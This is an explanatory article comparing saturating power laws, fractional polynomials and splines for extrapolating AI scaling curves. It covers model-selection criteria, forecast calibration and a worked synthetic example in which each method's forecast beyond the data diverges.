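# Fractional Polynomials, Splines and Fixed Power Laws for Extrapolating AI Scaling Curves

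## Scaling curves and why a power law is usually assumed

A scaling curve shows how an AI model's performance changes as its developers train it with more resources. Developers use such curves to plan a large model before they pay for it, and forecasters use them to estimate what future systems will be able to do. Both fit an equation to results from existing models, usually small or old ones, and use it to predict the performance of a model that does not exist yet. The prediction depends heavily on the type of equation they choose, called its functional form.

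Most people who study AI scaling fit a power law. Statisticians in medicine and other fields often choose the curve's shape based on the data. They use fractional polynomials, which are sums of one or two powers chosen from a short list, or splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly. It is unclear whether these flexible forms would predict AI performance better than a power law, or whether their error bars would reflect the uncertainty more accurately. Few studies have fitted them to AI scaling data, so much of the evidence comes from related equations or other fields.

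### Compute, loss and two power laws

A language model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Researchers write N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used in training. For ordinary language models C is roughly 6ND, so training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2×10^20 FLOPs.

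Loss is a model's average prediction error on text it was not trained on, so lower is better. The standard version averages the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token. A scaling law is a fitted equation that relates loss, or some other score, to compute, model size or the amount of training data.

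The plain power law is

L = A·C^(−α)

where A and α are constants estimated from the data. Ten times the compute multiplies loss by 10^(−α), wherever on the curve one starts. Taking logarithms gives log L = log A − α·log C, which is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic.

Text is never fully predictable, though, so loss cannot fall to zero. The saturating power law adds a floor:

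L = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, the value that loss approaches as scale grows without limit. "Fixed power law" normally refers to this form in comparisons with more flexible curves. It is not straight on logarithmic axes, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. Its slope there is −α·(L − E)/L, which is close to −α while loss is far above E and shrinks towards zero as loss approaches E. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that the excess loss, L − E, does follow a straight line on these axes. Drawing that line requires a value for E, which has to be estimated in the same fit.

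Suppose E is 2, α is 0.15 and the smallest run has a loss of 4. Every hundredfold increase in compute then halves the excess over E, so runs at 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 times the smallest compute have losses of 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25. A straight line through the first two runs on logarithmic axes would predict 2.25 for the third and about 1.7 for the fourth. But 1.7 is below the floor of 2, so no model of this kind could reach it with any amount of compute.

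### Few large runs, and long extrapolations

Settling such disagreements would require expensive training runs. Compute for training frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs about 3.5-fold, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. The largest run with a public Epoch AI estimate is Grok 4, at around 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports a historical median of three notable models a year that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run at the time.

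Smaller runs are easier to fund. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. A company can therefore afford a scaling ladder, a planned series of runs of increasing size, but with very few runs at the largest sizes.

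Forecasters outside the companies mostly have to work with past models, whose training compute, the horizontal axis of the scaling curve, is uncertain. Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP in a count from around mid-2025. For several of them it inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Past models also differ in data, architecture and training method, which a ladder holds fixed.

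There are few training runs at the largest scales, so predicting performance there requires extrapolation, which is prediction outside the range of the fitted data. Interpolation, or prediction inside that range, depends much less on the choice of curve, because any reasonable curve that passes near the runs on both sides of the target will give about the same answer. Outside the range, only the functional form constrains the curve, so two forms that agree to within a fraction of a percent on every fitted run can diverge steadily beyond the largest one.

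Long extrapolations sometimes succeed. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, fitted a scaling law to 136 combinations of compute budget and model size, none above 3×10^18 FLOP. The researchers then trained five more models at up to 113 times that compute, and the law predicted all five losses to within one percent. The conditions were favourable, because the study used one model family and one data set and tuned learning rates at every size. At fivefold growth a year, frontier training compute increases by a factor of 113 in only about three years.

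### Why forecasters assume a power law

Convention is a good part of why scaling curves are usually assumed to follow a power law. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 45 summarised their trends with a power law. According to *Skaling* (2026), frontier labs project their largest training runs almost exclusively with power laws in compute alone.

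This agreement may be weak evidence for the power law, because the papers in the survey mostly tested it over modest ranges. Only 13 of the 51 trained any model beyond 2 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can safely cover. Researchers who use the same form have also reached different conclusions. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used power laws to conclude that data should grow more slowly than model size. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues also used power laws but concluded that the two should grow about equally. Only 17 of the 51 papers came with their scores or model checkpoints, so an outsider would not have the data to refit the rest with a spline.

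A better argument for the power law is that it has few constants, two in the plain version and three in the saturating one. Most papers in the survey used fewer than 50 runs to fit each law, though the number ranged from 4 to several hundred. Each additional constant makes it easier to fit noise, which may do little harm inside the fitted range but can make the extrapolation badly wrong. The standard power-law forms can have this problem too. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found fits of almost equal quality whose extrapolations differ widely.

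Power laws also have theoretical support. The best-known derivation is in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020). A sentence or an image consists of thousands of numbers, but realistic ones vary in far fewer independent ways. Geometrically, they lie on a low-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, inside a high-dimensional space. The manifold's dimension is d.

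Suppose a model uses its N parameters to divide the manifold into N small cells and approximates the target function simply in each one. Covering a d-dimensional manifold takes about s^(−d) cells of side s, so s is proportional to N^(−1/d). Networks built from ReLUs, a common component, compute piecewise linear functions, so the relevant approximation within each cell is linear. If the target function is smooth, the error of a linear approximation is proportional to s². The usual loss measures grow with the square of the error, so the excess loss is proportional to s⁴, and therefore to N^(−4/d). This is a power law with exponent α = 4/d.

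The argument also explains why the loss of language models falls slowly as they grow. Halving the side of the cells takes 2^d times as many parameters, so a high-dimensional manifold means a small exponent. Sharma and Kaplan quote an exponent in model size of about 0.076 for language models. If the loss has no floor, halving it with that exponent takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

They tested the prediction by training "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks whose number of inputs they could set. The measured dimension was almost exactly 4/α. Language models fitted the prediction much less well. Their exponent implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90. This does not refute the theory, which strictly gives only a lower limit on the exponent, because a function with simple structure can be learned faster than a generic one. But it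 does mean that forecasters cannot use the theory to predict the exponent for language models.

The theory also doesn't guarantee a power law over any particular finite range. Sharma and Kaplan list several ways for the power law to end. With a limited data set, a growing model starts to overfit. If the data contain any randomness, loss plateaus. The manifold might also be shaped like a pancake, with a thin extra dimension that only very large models can resolve, and the slope could change beyond that size. The theory predicts that the power law lasts longer when d is larger, with the logarithm of the maximum model size proportional to d, but it does not predict where the power law ends for a given model family.

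Going from model size to compute requires a further assumption. Hoffmann and colleagues use the form L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with one term for limited parameters and one for limited data. If a developer keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, N and D both grow as the square root of compute C, and the excess loss L − E becomes a sum of two power laws in C with exponents α/2 and β/2. This sum is a single power law only if α equals β. Otherwise, the log-log plot of excess loss against compute bends slightly, and the term that falls more slowly dominates at large scale.

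Other theories explain the power law differently. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists explanations based on the dimension of the manifold, on the way networks pack many features into the same neurons, and on power laws already present in the tasks, and adds that the architecture and training algorithm may also matter. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) develops a newer view into the hypothesis that power-law loss can arise without any power law in the data, with exponents that stay the same when the data or architecture change. Because so many explanations lead to a power law, it is a sensible first guess. They do not make it a law in the physicist's sense, however, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponents are not necessarily universal. The theories also differ on what sets the exponent, and therefore on what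 would change it.

### Scoring a forecast

The practical test is to leave some of the largest runs out of the fit and see how well the curve predicts them. A standard measure of accuracy on these held-out runs is the root mean squared log error, RMSLE:

RMSLE = √( average of (log ŷ − log y)² )

Here ŷ is the predicted value and y the actual one. Because RMSLE uses logarithms, it measures proportional error. An RMSLE of 0.01 means predictions are typically off by about 1%, and 0.10 means about 10%. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which joins several power-law segments into one curve, uses RMSLE to compare functional forms.

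RMSLE ignores error bars, so forecasts that come with them need other measures as well. Interval coverage is the share of held-out values that fall inside the stated intervals. A forecast is calibrated if stated and actual coverage agree. In the words of *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018), the outcome should fall in a 90% interval "approximately 90% of the time". Calibration error is the gap between the two, averaged over several levels such as 50%, 80% and 90%. (Some researchers square the gaps first.)

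The log-likelihood of held-out points measures both the accuracy and the calibration of a probabilistic forecast. It is the logarithm of the probability density the forecast placed on the value that occurred, averaged over the held-out points. Higher is better, and a forecast scores lower if it is confidently wrong or spreads its probability more widely than necessary. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) reports this score next to RMSLE.

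A made-up case with ten held-out runs shows how much these measures can differ. Forecast A misses the ten losses by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.0%, but its 90% intervals extend only 0.4% on either side. Forecast B's errors are ten times as large, and its intervals extend 16% on either side. Forecast C makes the same predictions as A, but its intervals extend 1.6% on either side. All three assume bell-shaped errors in log loss.

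| Forecast | RMSLE | Runs inside the 90% interval | Calibration error (50%, 80% and 90% levels) | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, overconfident | 0.01 | 3 of 10 | 50 points | −3.0 |
| B: inaccurate, calibrated | 0.10 | 9 of 10 | 0 points | 0.9 |
| C: accurate, calibrated | 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0 points | 3.2 |

A is ten times as accurate as B, but the actual results fell outside A's intervals seven times out of ten. B is well calibrated but not much use for choosing between two designs that differ by 3%. B scores higher than A on log-likelihood, and C scores well above both.

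With real scaling data, calibration is much harder to check than accuracy because there are few large runs to hold out. Suppose a study holds out five, and all five fall inside its 90% intervals. This would happen 59% of the time if the intervals were properly calibrated, but it would also happen 17% of the time if they really covered only 70%. Both figures assume independent errors, which are rare among runs from one ladder because an error in the fitted exponent tends to make the largest runs miss in the same direction.

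## How fractional polynomials and splines choose a curve

With a power law, the forecaster chooses the shape of the scaling curve in advance and uses the data only to estimate its constants. With a fractional polynomial, the forecaster also uses the data to choose the powers. With a spline, the curve can bend differently in each part of the range to fit the data.

### A short list of powers

Fractional polynomials come from medical statistics. Royston and Altman proposed them in *Regression Using Fractional Polynomials of Continuous Covariates* (1994) as an alternative to the quadratic curves that researchers usually fitted to curved relationships. They argued that low-order polynomials offer few shapes and that high-order ones may fit badly at the extremes of the data. A textbook excerpt from the University Medical Center Freiburg traces their idea to Box and Tidwell, who in 1962 proposed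 a method for estimating the best power of a variable. Royston and Altman instead chose the powers from a small fixed set.

For a variable x, the one-term and two-term forms are

y = β₀ + β₁·x^p

y = β₀ + β₁·x^p + β₂·x^q

where p and q come from the list {−2, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3}. Any number to the power 0 is 1, which would only duplicate the constant β₀, so power 0 means log x instead. If p and q are equal, the two terms would merge into one, so the second becomes β₂·x^p·log x. Powers 1 and 2 therefore give an ordinary quadratic in x, and a repeated power 0 gives a quadratic in log x. The variable has to be positive, which compute always is.

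The list gives 8 one-term curves and 36 two-term curves. Of the two-term curves, 28 use two different powers and 8 use the same power twice. Once the powers are fixed, the equation is linear in the β constants, so ordinary least squares finds their best values directly, and a computer can fit all 44 curves almost instantly.

The best two-term curve always fits the data at least as well as the best one-term curve, so picking the closest fit would nearly always mean picking two terms. Analysts guard against this with a closed test, a sequence of significance tests that stops at the first one that is not significant. Royston (2017), in *Model selection for univariable fractional polynomials*, credits the procedure to a 2001 paper by Ambler and Royston. It compares deviances, where the deviance is minus twice the logarithm of the maximised likelihood and a lower value means a closer fit:

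1. Test the best two-term curve against a model without x, on 4 degrees of freedom (two powers and two coefficients). If the difference is not significant, leave x out.
2. Test it against a straight line in x, on 3 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, use the line.
3. Test it against the best one-term curve, on 2 degrees of freedom. If the difference is significant, use two terms, and otherwise one.

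Royston's worked example shows that the chosen curve can depend on how many terms the procedure allows. He modelled the square root of an antibody's concentration in the blood of 298 children as a function of their age. The best two-term curve, with powers −2 and 2, had a deviance of 319.4, and the best one-term curve, a logarithm, had a deviance of 327.4. The difference was significant (p = 0.020), so the procedure chose two terms. But when Royston allowed up to four terms, it chose the logarithm. The test now compared the logarithm with a four-term curve, whose superfluous constants probably made the test less able to detect a real difference. The two chosen curves fit the data about equally well, with typical errors of 0.416 and 0.421. Beyond the age of the oldest child, however, the two-term curve grows with the square of age, while the one-term curve grows only with its logarithm.

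These results came from 298 observations. The University of Freiburg's *Fractional Polynomials*, a guide to the method, warns that small samples and single influential observations can strongly affect which function the procedure selects. A scaling ladder often has both problems, because it has few runs and the largest may be far from the others.

### The saturating power law as a fractional polynomial

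The one-term form for loss L as a function of compute C is L = β₀ + β₁·C^p. If p is negative and β₁ is positive, this is the saturating power law L = E + A·C^(−α), except that α can only be 0.5, 1 or 2. The next power on the list is 0, which gives L = β₀ + β₁·log C, a curve with no floor where every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same amount.

Scaling exponents often fall in the gap between the powers 0 and −0.5. Sharma and Kaplan's exponent for language models, for example, was about 0.076 in model size. The invented runs in the previous section had α = 0.15 and losses of 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25, so each hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by half as much as the one before. Neither power fits these losses well, because power −0.5 would make each drop a tenth of the one before and power 0 would make all the drops equal. A two-term curve with the repeated power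 0 fits better, coming within 0.04 of all four losses, but its lowest point is almost exactly at the largest run and it predicts rising loss beyond that.

A forecaster can add more powers to the default eight. Adding −0.05, −0.10 and so on down to −0.45 makes 17 powers, which yield 17 one-term and 153 two-term curves. The negative one-term curves are then mostly saturating power laws with α rounded to the nearest 0.05. They have the same three constants as the fixed law and add no new shapes, so fitting them is a slightly coarser way of fitting that law.

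The two-term curves add a second power law when both powers are negative. The result, a floor plus two power laws, is the shape that Hoffmann and colleagues' equation takes when the ratio of tokens to parameters is constant. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted this shape to language-model losses, but estimated the exponents freely instead of choosing them from a list. A single power law was too low at small scales and too high at large ones, so it extrapolated poorly. The estimated floor was 1.042 with one power law and 0.106 with two.

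A list of candidate exponents may not need very fine steps. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, the exponent of a single power law depends on the irreducible loss that the analyst assumes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports 95% confidence intervals of at most ±0.001 around its fitted compute exponents, much narrower than a step of 0.05, but such a narrow interval means little if the irreducible loss is uncertain.

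A finely spaced list of candidate powers also makes two-term fits unstable, because neighbouring powers are nearly interchangeable. For five runs spaced tenfold apart in compute, the correlation between C^(−0.10) and C^(−0.15) is 0.998. Least squares can then give the two terms large coefficients of opposite sign, so that the terms nearly cancel within the range of the data but not outside it.

Another option is to use log C as the variable and keep the original list of powers. This spreads the runs out more evenly, but it makes the fit depend on the unit of compute. When C is the variable, changing the unit only multiplies it by a constant, and the coefficients can compensate. The same change adds a constant to log C, and the coefficients can't compensate for that. Suppose the runs go from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs. In FLOPs, log₁₀ C goes from 18 to 22, and 57% of the fall in (log₁₀ C)^(−2) happens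 by the middle of that range. In units of 10^17 FLOPs, log₁₀ C goes from 1 to 5, and 93% of the fall happens by the middle. A forecaster would have to justify the choice of unit or try several.

Negative powers of log C also approach their floor extremely slowly. With power −1 and compute in FLOPs, halving the excess loss at 10^20 FLOPs would take 10^40 FLOPs. None of these curves is a saturating power law. But if the outcome is log L rather than L, a straight line in log C is the plain power law. The second step of the closed test then tests the plain power law against a more curved alternative. The plain power law is a more sensible default than a loss that falls in a straight line with compute.

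### Splines: polynomial pieces and knots

The word "spline" originally meant a thin strip of wood or metal that draughtsmen bent around weights to draw smooth curves (Perperoglou, Sauerbrei and colleagues, 2019, *A review of spline function procedures in R*). In statistics, a spline is a chain of polynomials that meet at points called knots. For scaling data, the natural horizontal variable is x = log C, since developers usually space their runs by multiples of compute.

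The standard choice is a cubic spline. With one knot, at x = τ, it has a separate cubic on each side. Two unrelated cubics would have eight constants, four each, but would leave a jump at the knot. Requiring them to have the same height, slope and curvature there removes three constants and leaves five. *Shared Concepts*, part of the documentation for the SAS statistics package, gives K + d + 1 as the number of constants in a spline of degree d with K knots, so a cubic spline has K + 4.

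Fitting the pieces separately and then forcing them to agree would be awkward. Analysts write the curve as a weighted sum of basis functions instead, meaning fixed curves that they choose before the fit. For one knot, the simplest version is

f(x) = β₀ + β₁·x + β₂·x² + β₃·x³ + β₄·(x − τ)³₊

where the plus sign means that the last term is zero to the left of the knot. At the knot itself that term has zero height, slope and curvature, so it joins the rest smoothly, and further right it bends the curve away from the original cubic. Each additional knot adds one more such term. Since the basis functions are fixed, ordinary least squares can estimate the weights. Most software uses a different set, called B-splines, which are smooth bumps that each cover only a few neighbouring intervals. According to SAS, both sets give the same fitted curve in exact arithmetic, but B-splines are less prone to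 rounding errors.

Perperoglou and colleagues conclude that the choice of basis and polynomial degree matters much less than the number and spacing of the knots and any penalty on wiggliness, and makes little difference to the fit. They illustrate this with body-fat measurements from 892 women and girls in West Africa. At their default settings, one R routine fitted a straight line to these data and another fitted a very wiggly curve with 45 degrees of freedom. About four degrees of freedom gave a reasonable fit.

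A common rule places knots at evenly spaced quantiles of the data, so that each interval contains a similar number of observations. This suits medical data but not scaling ladders, where most runs tend to be small. So the rule puts most of the knots, and most of the flexibility, far from the region the forecast depends on.

### Natural, penalised and monotone splines

Ordinary cubic splines are least reliable at the ends of the data. *Moving Beyond Linearity* (James, 2021), a textbook chapter, shows their confidence bands becoming very wide there. A natural spline reduces this problem by forcing the curve to be straight beyond the outermost knots. This removes the quadratic and cubic terms on both sides, so a natural cubic spline with K knots has K constants instead of K + 4. Published counts differ slightly because some leave out the intercept or the two end knots. With three knots, the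 spline has as many constants as the saturating power law.

The form of a natural spline's straight tail depends on the axes. If a forecaster fits log L against log C, the spline extrapolates as a power law with no floor, and its exponent is the slope at the last knot. If the forecaster fits L itself against log C, the tail is a straight line in log C that eventually predicts a negative loss.

Penalised splines avoid the choice of knots by using a large number of them and discouraging wiggles. A smoothing spline puts a knot at every distinct value of x and minimises

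Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ·∫ f″(x)² dx

The first part measures how far the curve is from the data and the second how much it bends. With λ = 0 the curve passes through every point, and as λ grows without limit it becomes a straight line. P-splines, a popular variant, usually have 10 to 40 evenly spaced knots and penalise differences between neighbouring weights. Because the penalty limits how freely the weights can vary, statisticians measure the curve's flexibility by its effective degrees of freedom, which fall towards two as λ increases. Belias, Rovers and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting personalised absolute treatment effects in individual participant data meta‐analysis*, describe the penalty as accepting some bias in return for a more stable curve. On log-log axes that bias is towards the plain power law, which may suit scaling data.

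Loss normally falls as compute grows, and a monotone spline builds this into the fit. Ramsay (1988), in *Monotone Regression Splines in Action*, made such curves from basis functions called I-splines. Each I-spline is the running total of a non-negative bump, so it rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level. A weighted sum of I-splines with no negative weights never falls, and reversing its sign gives a curve that never rises. Functions whose fitted weight is zero drop out, so the data help decide how many constants the curve has.

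Meyer (2008), in *Inference Using Shape-Restricted Regression Splines*, showed that a correct constraint of this kind always brings a spline's fitted curve closer to the truth. The constraint also makes the number of knots matter less, though it can still matter. In simulations with 40 observations, a monotone spline with two knots had a typical error of 0.31 when the true relationship was a straight line, compared with 0.36 for a penalised spline. When the true relationship was a steep S-shape, the monotone spline's error was 0.47 with two knots and 0.35 with four, compared with 0.41 for the penalised spline.

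*Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (Zheng, Worku and colleagues, 2024) limits a spline's first and second derivatives, which can make it monotone, convex or concave. A saturating power law is both decreasing and convex in log C, so a spline constrained to be both would share those features without assuming an exponent. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits I-splines, which are monotone, to AI benchmark scores as a function of pretraining compute, with a transformation that keeps the scores between 0 and 1. However, every I-spline is level beyond the last data point, so a forecast from the basic version would show no further improvement.

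| Form | Constants, including the intercept | What the analyst has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | 2 | Nothing further |
| Saturating power law | 3 | Nothing further |
| One-term fractional polynomial | 3, one of them the power | List of powers |
| Two-term fractional polynomial | 5, two of them powers | List of powers |
| Cubic spline with K knots | K + 4 | Number and position of knots |
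| Natural cubic spline with K knots, including the outermost | K | Number and position of knots |
| Penalised spline | Effective number, from about 2 up to the number of basis functions | Size of the penalty λ |
| Monotone spline | At most that of the same spline without the constraint | Number and position of knots |

### AIC and cross-validation

Analysts need some rule for choosing the number of terms, the knots or the penalty, and the two most common are Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and cross-validation. AIC adds a charge for complexity to the deviance:

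AIC = deviance + 2k

where k is the number of estimated constants. The model with the lowest AIC wins, so an extra constant has to lower the deviance by more than 2. Sauerbrei, Perperoglou and colleagues (2019), in *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis*, point out that for a single added constant this is equivalent to a significance test with a threshold of p = 0.157, which is much more lenient than the usual 0.05. A stricter relative, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), replaces the 2 with the natural logarithm of the sample size.

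On Royston's antibody data, AIC selects the two-term curve (329.4, against 333.4 for the logarithm), and would still select it if he allowed three or four terms. BIC selects the logarithm. Two respectable criteria, applied to data from the same 298 children, therefore select curves that extrapolate very differently.

With a dozen training runs, the penalty for complexity should be much higher. A standard small-sample correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to AIC, where n is the number of observations and k is the number of estimated parameters, including the error variance. For 12 runs, the correction is 5.7 for the saturating power law and 16.8 for a two-term fractional polynomial, so the more flexible curve has to fit far better to be chosen.

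Cross-validation measures prediction error directly. In the ten-fold version that James describes, the analyst removes a tenth of the data, fits the curve to the rest, predicts the removed points and repeats this until every point has been removed once. The analyst then chooses the setting with the smallest total error. Belias and colleagues describe the leave-one-out version, which removes one observation at a time and is a common way to set λ.

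Both methods reward accuracy inside the observed range. Sauerbrei and colleagues describe AIC as an approximation to how well a model would fit an independent sample from the same population. For a scaling ladder, that would be a second set of runs of the same sizes, rather than a run a hundred times larger. Cross-validation has the same limitation because it removes points without regard to their position. If an analyst leaves out each of 12 runs of different sizes in turn, ten have neighbours on both sides. Only the largest run tests upward extrapolation, and only by one step. A curve can score well on average and still miss that run badly.

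Forecasters could instead choose the form that best predicts the largest runs when fitted to the smaller ones. But they would then need still larger runs to test that form fairly, because they had already used the largest ones to choose it.

When the analyst chooses the shape from the data, standard software also computes confidence intervals as if the final equation had been known from the beginning. Simulations have repeatedly found these intervals too narrow, a problem the statistician Leo Breiman called a "quiet scandal" in 1992. One remedy that Sauerbrei and colleagues discuss is the bootstrap, which draws many new data sets at random from the original, with replacement, and repeats the whole selection on each. The spread of the resulting curves then includes uncertainty about the shape. With 12 runs, though, about 35% of the new data sets would omit the largest run, and the curves can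 only take shapes on the analyst's list.

### Global curves and local pieces

Each term of a fractional polynomial extends over the whole range, so every run affects the whole curve, including the part beyond the data. The last piece of a spline depends mainly on the runs near it. If one regularity holds at all scales, the fractional polynomial has the advantage, because dozens of small runs help to determine its forecast. If the slope changes partway, those small runs bias the fractional polynomial's forecast but have little effect on the forecast of a spline with a knot near the change. The spline's forecast then depends on a few of the largest runs. According to the University of Freiburg guide, fractional polynomials also cannot fit local features or, in their standard form, S-shaped curves, although an extension adds S-shapes.

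Statisticians developed both methods mainly to describe relationships within data, such as how risk varies with age or blood pressure. Sauerbrei and colleagues say that such modelling does not aim directly for the best predictions, though a good description often predicts acceptably too. They mean predictions for new patients who resemble those already in the data. Medical researchers rarely need to predict far outside the range of their data.

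Comparisons between the methods reflect this purpose. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) tested several flexible methods on 1,500 simulated data sets of 2,000 to 30,000 people, with five true shapes. Penalised splines, natural splines and fractional polynomials were almost equally accurate, and B-splines without a penalty were consistently worse. But the study scored accuracy only over the central 95% of the horizontal variable, which leaves out even the edges of the data.

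Sedki and colleagues note that errors in the horizontal variable generally make a curved relationship look straighter. This matters for forecasts from past models because their training compute is often only an estimate, so a scaling curve through them may look straighter than it really is.

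## One small data set fitted several ways

Made-up data allow a clean comparison of these forms, because the equation behind the data is known. Take the saturating power law from the earlier examples,

L = 2 + 2·C^(−0.15)

with compute C measured in multiples of the smallest run. Suppose a developer trains five models, at C = 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Their losses are 4.000, 3.416, 3.002, 2.710 and 2.502, with no noise at all. The task is to predict the loss at C = 1,000,000, a hundred times the largest run. The right answer is 2.25.

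### Seven forecasts from the same five losses

A saturating power law fitted to these losses recovers all three constants exactly and predicts a loss of 2.25. This isn't evidence for the law, because the losses were generated from it. The example is useful for showing how the other forms go wrong.

Of the eight powers of C tried for a one-term fractional polynomial, power 0, the logarithm, fits best, with a sum of squared errors of 0.055. The fitted curve is L = 3.866 − 0.370·log₁₀ C, which predicts 1.65. This is 0.61 too low and below the irreducible loss of 2. The second-best power, −0.5, has a sum of squared errors of 0.154 and predicts 2.73. Switching from the best power to the second-best changes the forecast by more than 1, while the loss falls by only 1.5 across all five runs.

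Two terms fit much better. Of the 36 possible pairs, the repeated power 0 comes closest, with a sum of squared errors of 0.0007:

L = 3.991 − 0.620·log₁₀ C + 0.0625·(log₁₀ C)²

This curve is within 0.018 of every run, so the fit would look excellent on a graph. But the curve reaches its lowest point, 2.45, at about C = 92,000 and then rises. Its forecast of 2.52 is slightly worse than the largest run's loss. Requiring loss to fall over the observed range would not exclude this curve, because it turns upward only after the last run. The second-best pair, powers −0.5 and 0, is within 0.031 of every run and predicts 1.99. The two best pairs' forecasts are therefore more than 0.5 apart, on opposite sides of the true loss.

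The usual selection rules do not help much here. Going from one term to two lowers the deviance by 21.7, and the closed test requires only 6.0 at the 5% level, so it selects the curve that turns upward. The small-sample correction to AIC cannot be calculated from five runs, because it requires at least two more runs than estimated parameters, and even the saturating power law has four parameters, counting the noise variance. Adding −0.15 to the list of powers would recover the true curve, but the resulting model would be the saturating power law.

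A spline's prediction depends on the axes and the knots. A linear spline joins straight segments at the knots. With both axes logarithmic and a knot at every run, it passes through all five points, and extending its last segment predicts 2.13. A least-squares fit with a single knot predicts 2.09 if the knot is at C = 100 and 2.19 if it is at C = 1,000. A natural cubic spline through all five points on the same axes predicts 2.15. An ordinary cubic spline with one knot at C = 100, fitted to loss rather than log loss against log C, also passes through every point and predicts 2.22.

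| Form | Largest miss on the five runs | Forecast at C = 1,000,000 | What the curve does further out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating power law | 0 | 2.25 | Levels off at 2 |
| Plain power law | 0.11 | 1.93 | Falls towards 0 |
| One-term fractional polynomial | 0.13 | 1.65 | Falls without limit |
| Two-term fractional polynomial | 0.02 | 2.52 | Rises without limit |
| Linear spline, log-log axes | 0 | 2.13 | Falls towards 0 |
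| Natural cubic spline, log-log axes | 0 | 2.15 | Falls towards 0 |
| Cubic spline, loss against log C | 0 | 2.22 | Falls without limit |

The three splines fit all five points exactly because each has five constants. The fit therefore cannot be used to check the splines, and it leaves no residuals for calculating error bars.

The fractional polynomials do leave residuals, but the error bars computed from them are wrong. Standard 90% intervals for the fitted curve at the target are 1.22 to 2.07 for the one-term form and 2.30 to 2.74 for the two-term form, and both exclude 2.25. The calculation treats the residuals as random noise around a correct curve, when they are signs that the curve is incorrect. It also doesn't account for the search over powers.

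### What the equations do outside the data

The equation alone determines each of these tails. A one-term fractional polynomial levels off only if its power is negative. If the power is 0 or positive, a curve that falls across the data keeps falling and eventually predicts a negative loss. The logarithm fitted above falls below the true floor of 2 at about C = 110,000 and reaches zero at about 3×10^10.

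Two-term curves have more possible tails. Sauerbrei and colleagues explain that these curves either move in one direction or have a single maximum or minimum, and that they level off only when both powers are negative. The repeated power −0.5 fits these five losses best among the pairs that level off. But its floor is 2.48, so it predicts a loss of 2.49 and almost no further progress.

An ordinary cubic spline continues its last cubic piece indefinitely. In the example, the curve is very accurate at C = 1,000,000 but drops below the floor before C = 100,000,000. A natural spline has straight ends, so it cannot bend any further. *A Spline‐Based Approach to Smoothly Constrain Hazard Ratios*, a paper on medical survival data, lists this as a benefit for extrapolation.

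Here, though, the true curve keeps flattening on log-log axes as it approaches its floor, so a straight tail cannot follow it. The linear spline drops below the floor at about C = 6.5 million, and the natural cubic spline at about 10 million. Both are fairly accurate at C = 1,000,000 only because the slope has not yet changed much since the last two runs. The I-splines described earlier have the opposite problem. One that fits the largest run exactly would predict 2.50 at every larger scale.

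Because splines are local, the forecast from the linear spline with a knot at every run depends only on the last two losses. An error in the largest run's loss would change this forecast more than twice as much as it would change the forecast from a straight line in log C.

### A bend beyond the last run

So far the true curve has continued unchanged past the largest run. Suppose instead that its exponent doubles from 0.15 to 0.30 at C = 10,000, perhaps because larger models acquire some useful ability. The true loss at C = 1,000,000 is then 2.13. The five observed losses don't change, so every method produces the same curve and forecast as before. The linear spline's forecast is now almost exactly right, and the saturating power law's is 0.13 too high.

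Or suppose that progress stops at C = 10,000, for example because the developer has run out of useful data, and the loss stays at 2.50. The two-term fractional polynomial, with its implausible upward turn, is now within 0.02 of the truth, while the saturating power law is 0.25 too low. The ranking of the forms depends entirely on which of the three futures occurs, and no analysis of these five points could distinguish between them.

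Both of these bends are sudden. A gradual bend affects the losses before it is complete, so it could in principle be detected early. Suppose the exponent changes smoothly from 0.15 to 0.30 around C = 100,000, with the excess loss multiplied by (1 + C/100,000)^(−0.15). This lowers the loss by 0.076 at the target but by only 0.007 at the largest observed run. A developer would have to measure loss to within about 0.3% to notice the difference, and would then have to distinguish a bend from a slightly different floor.

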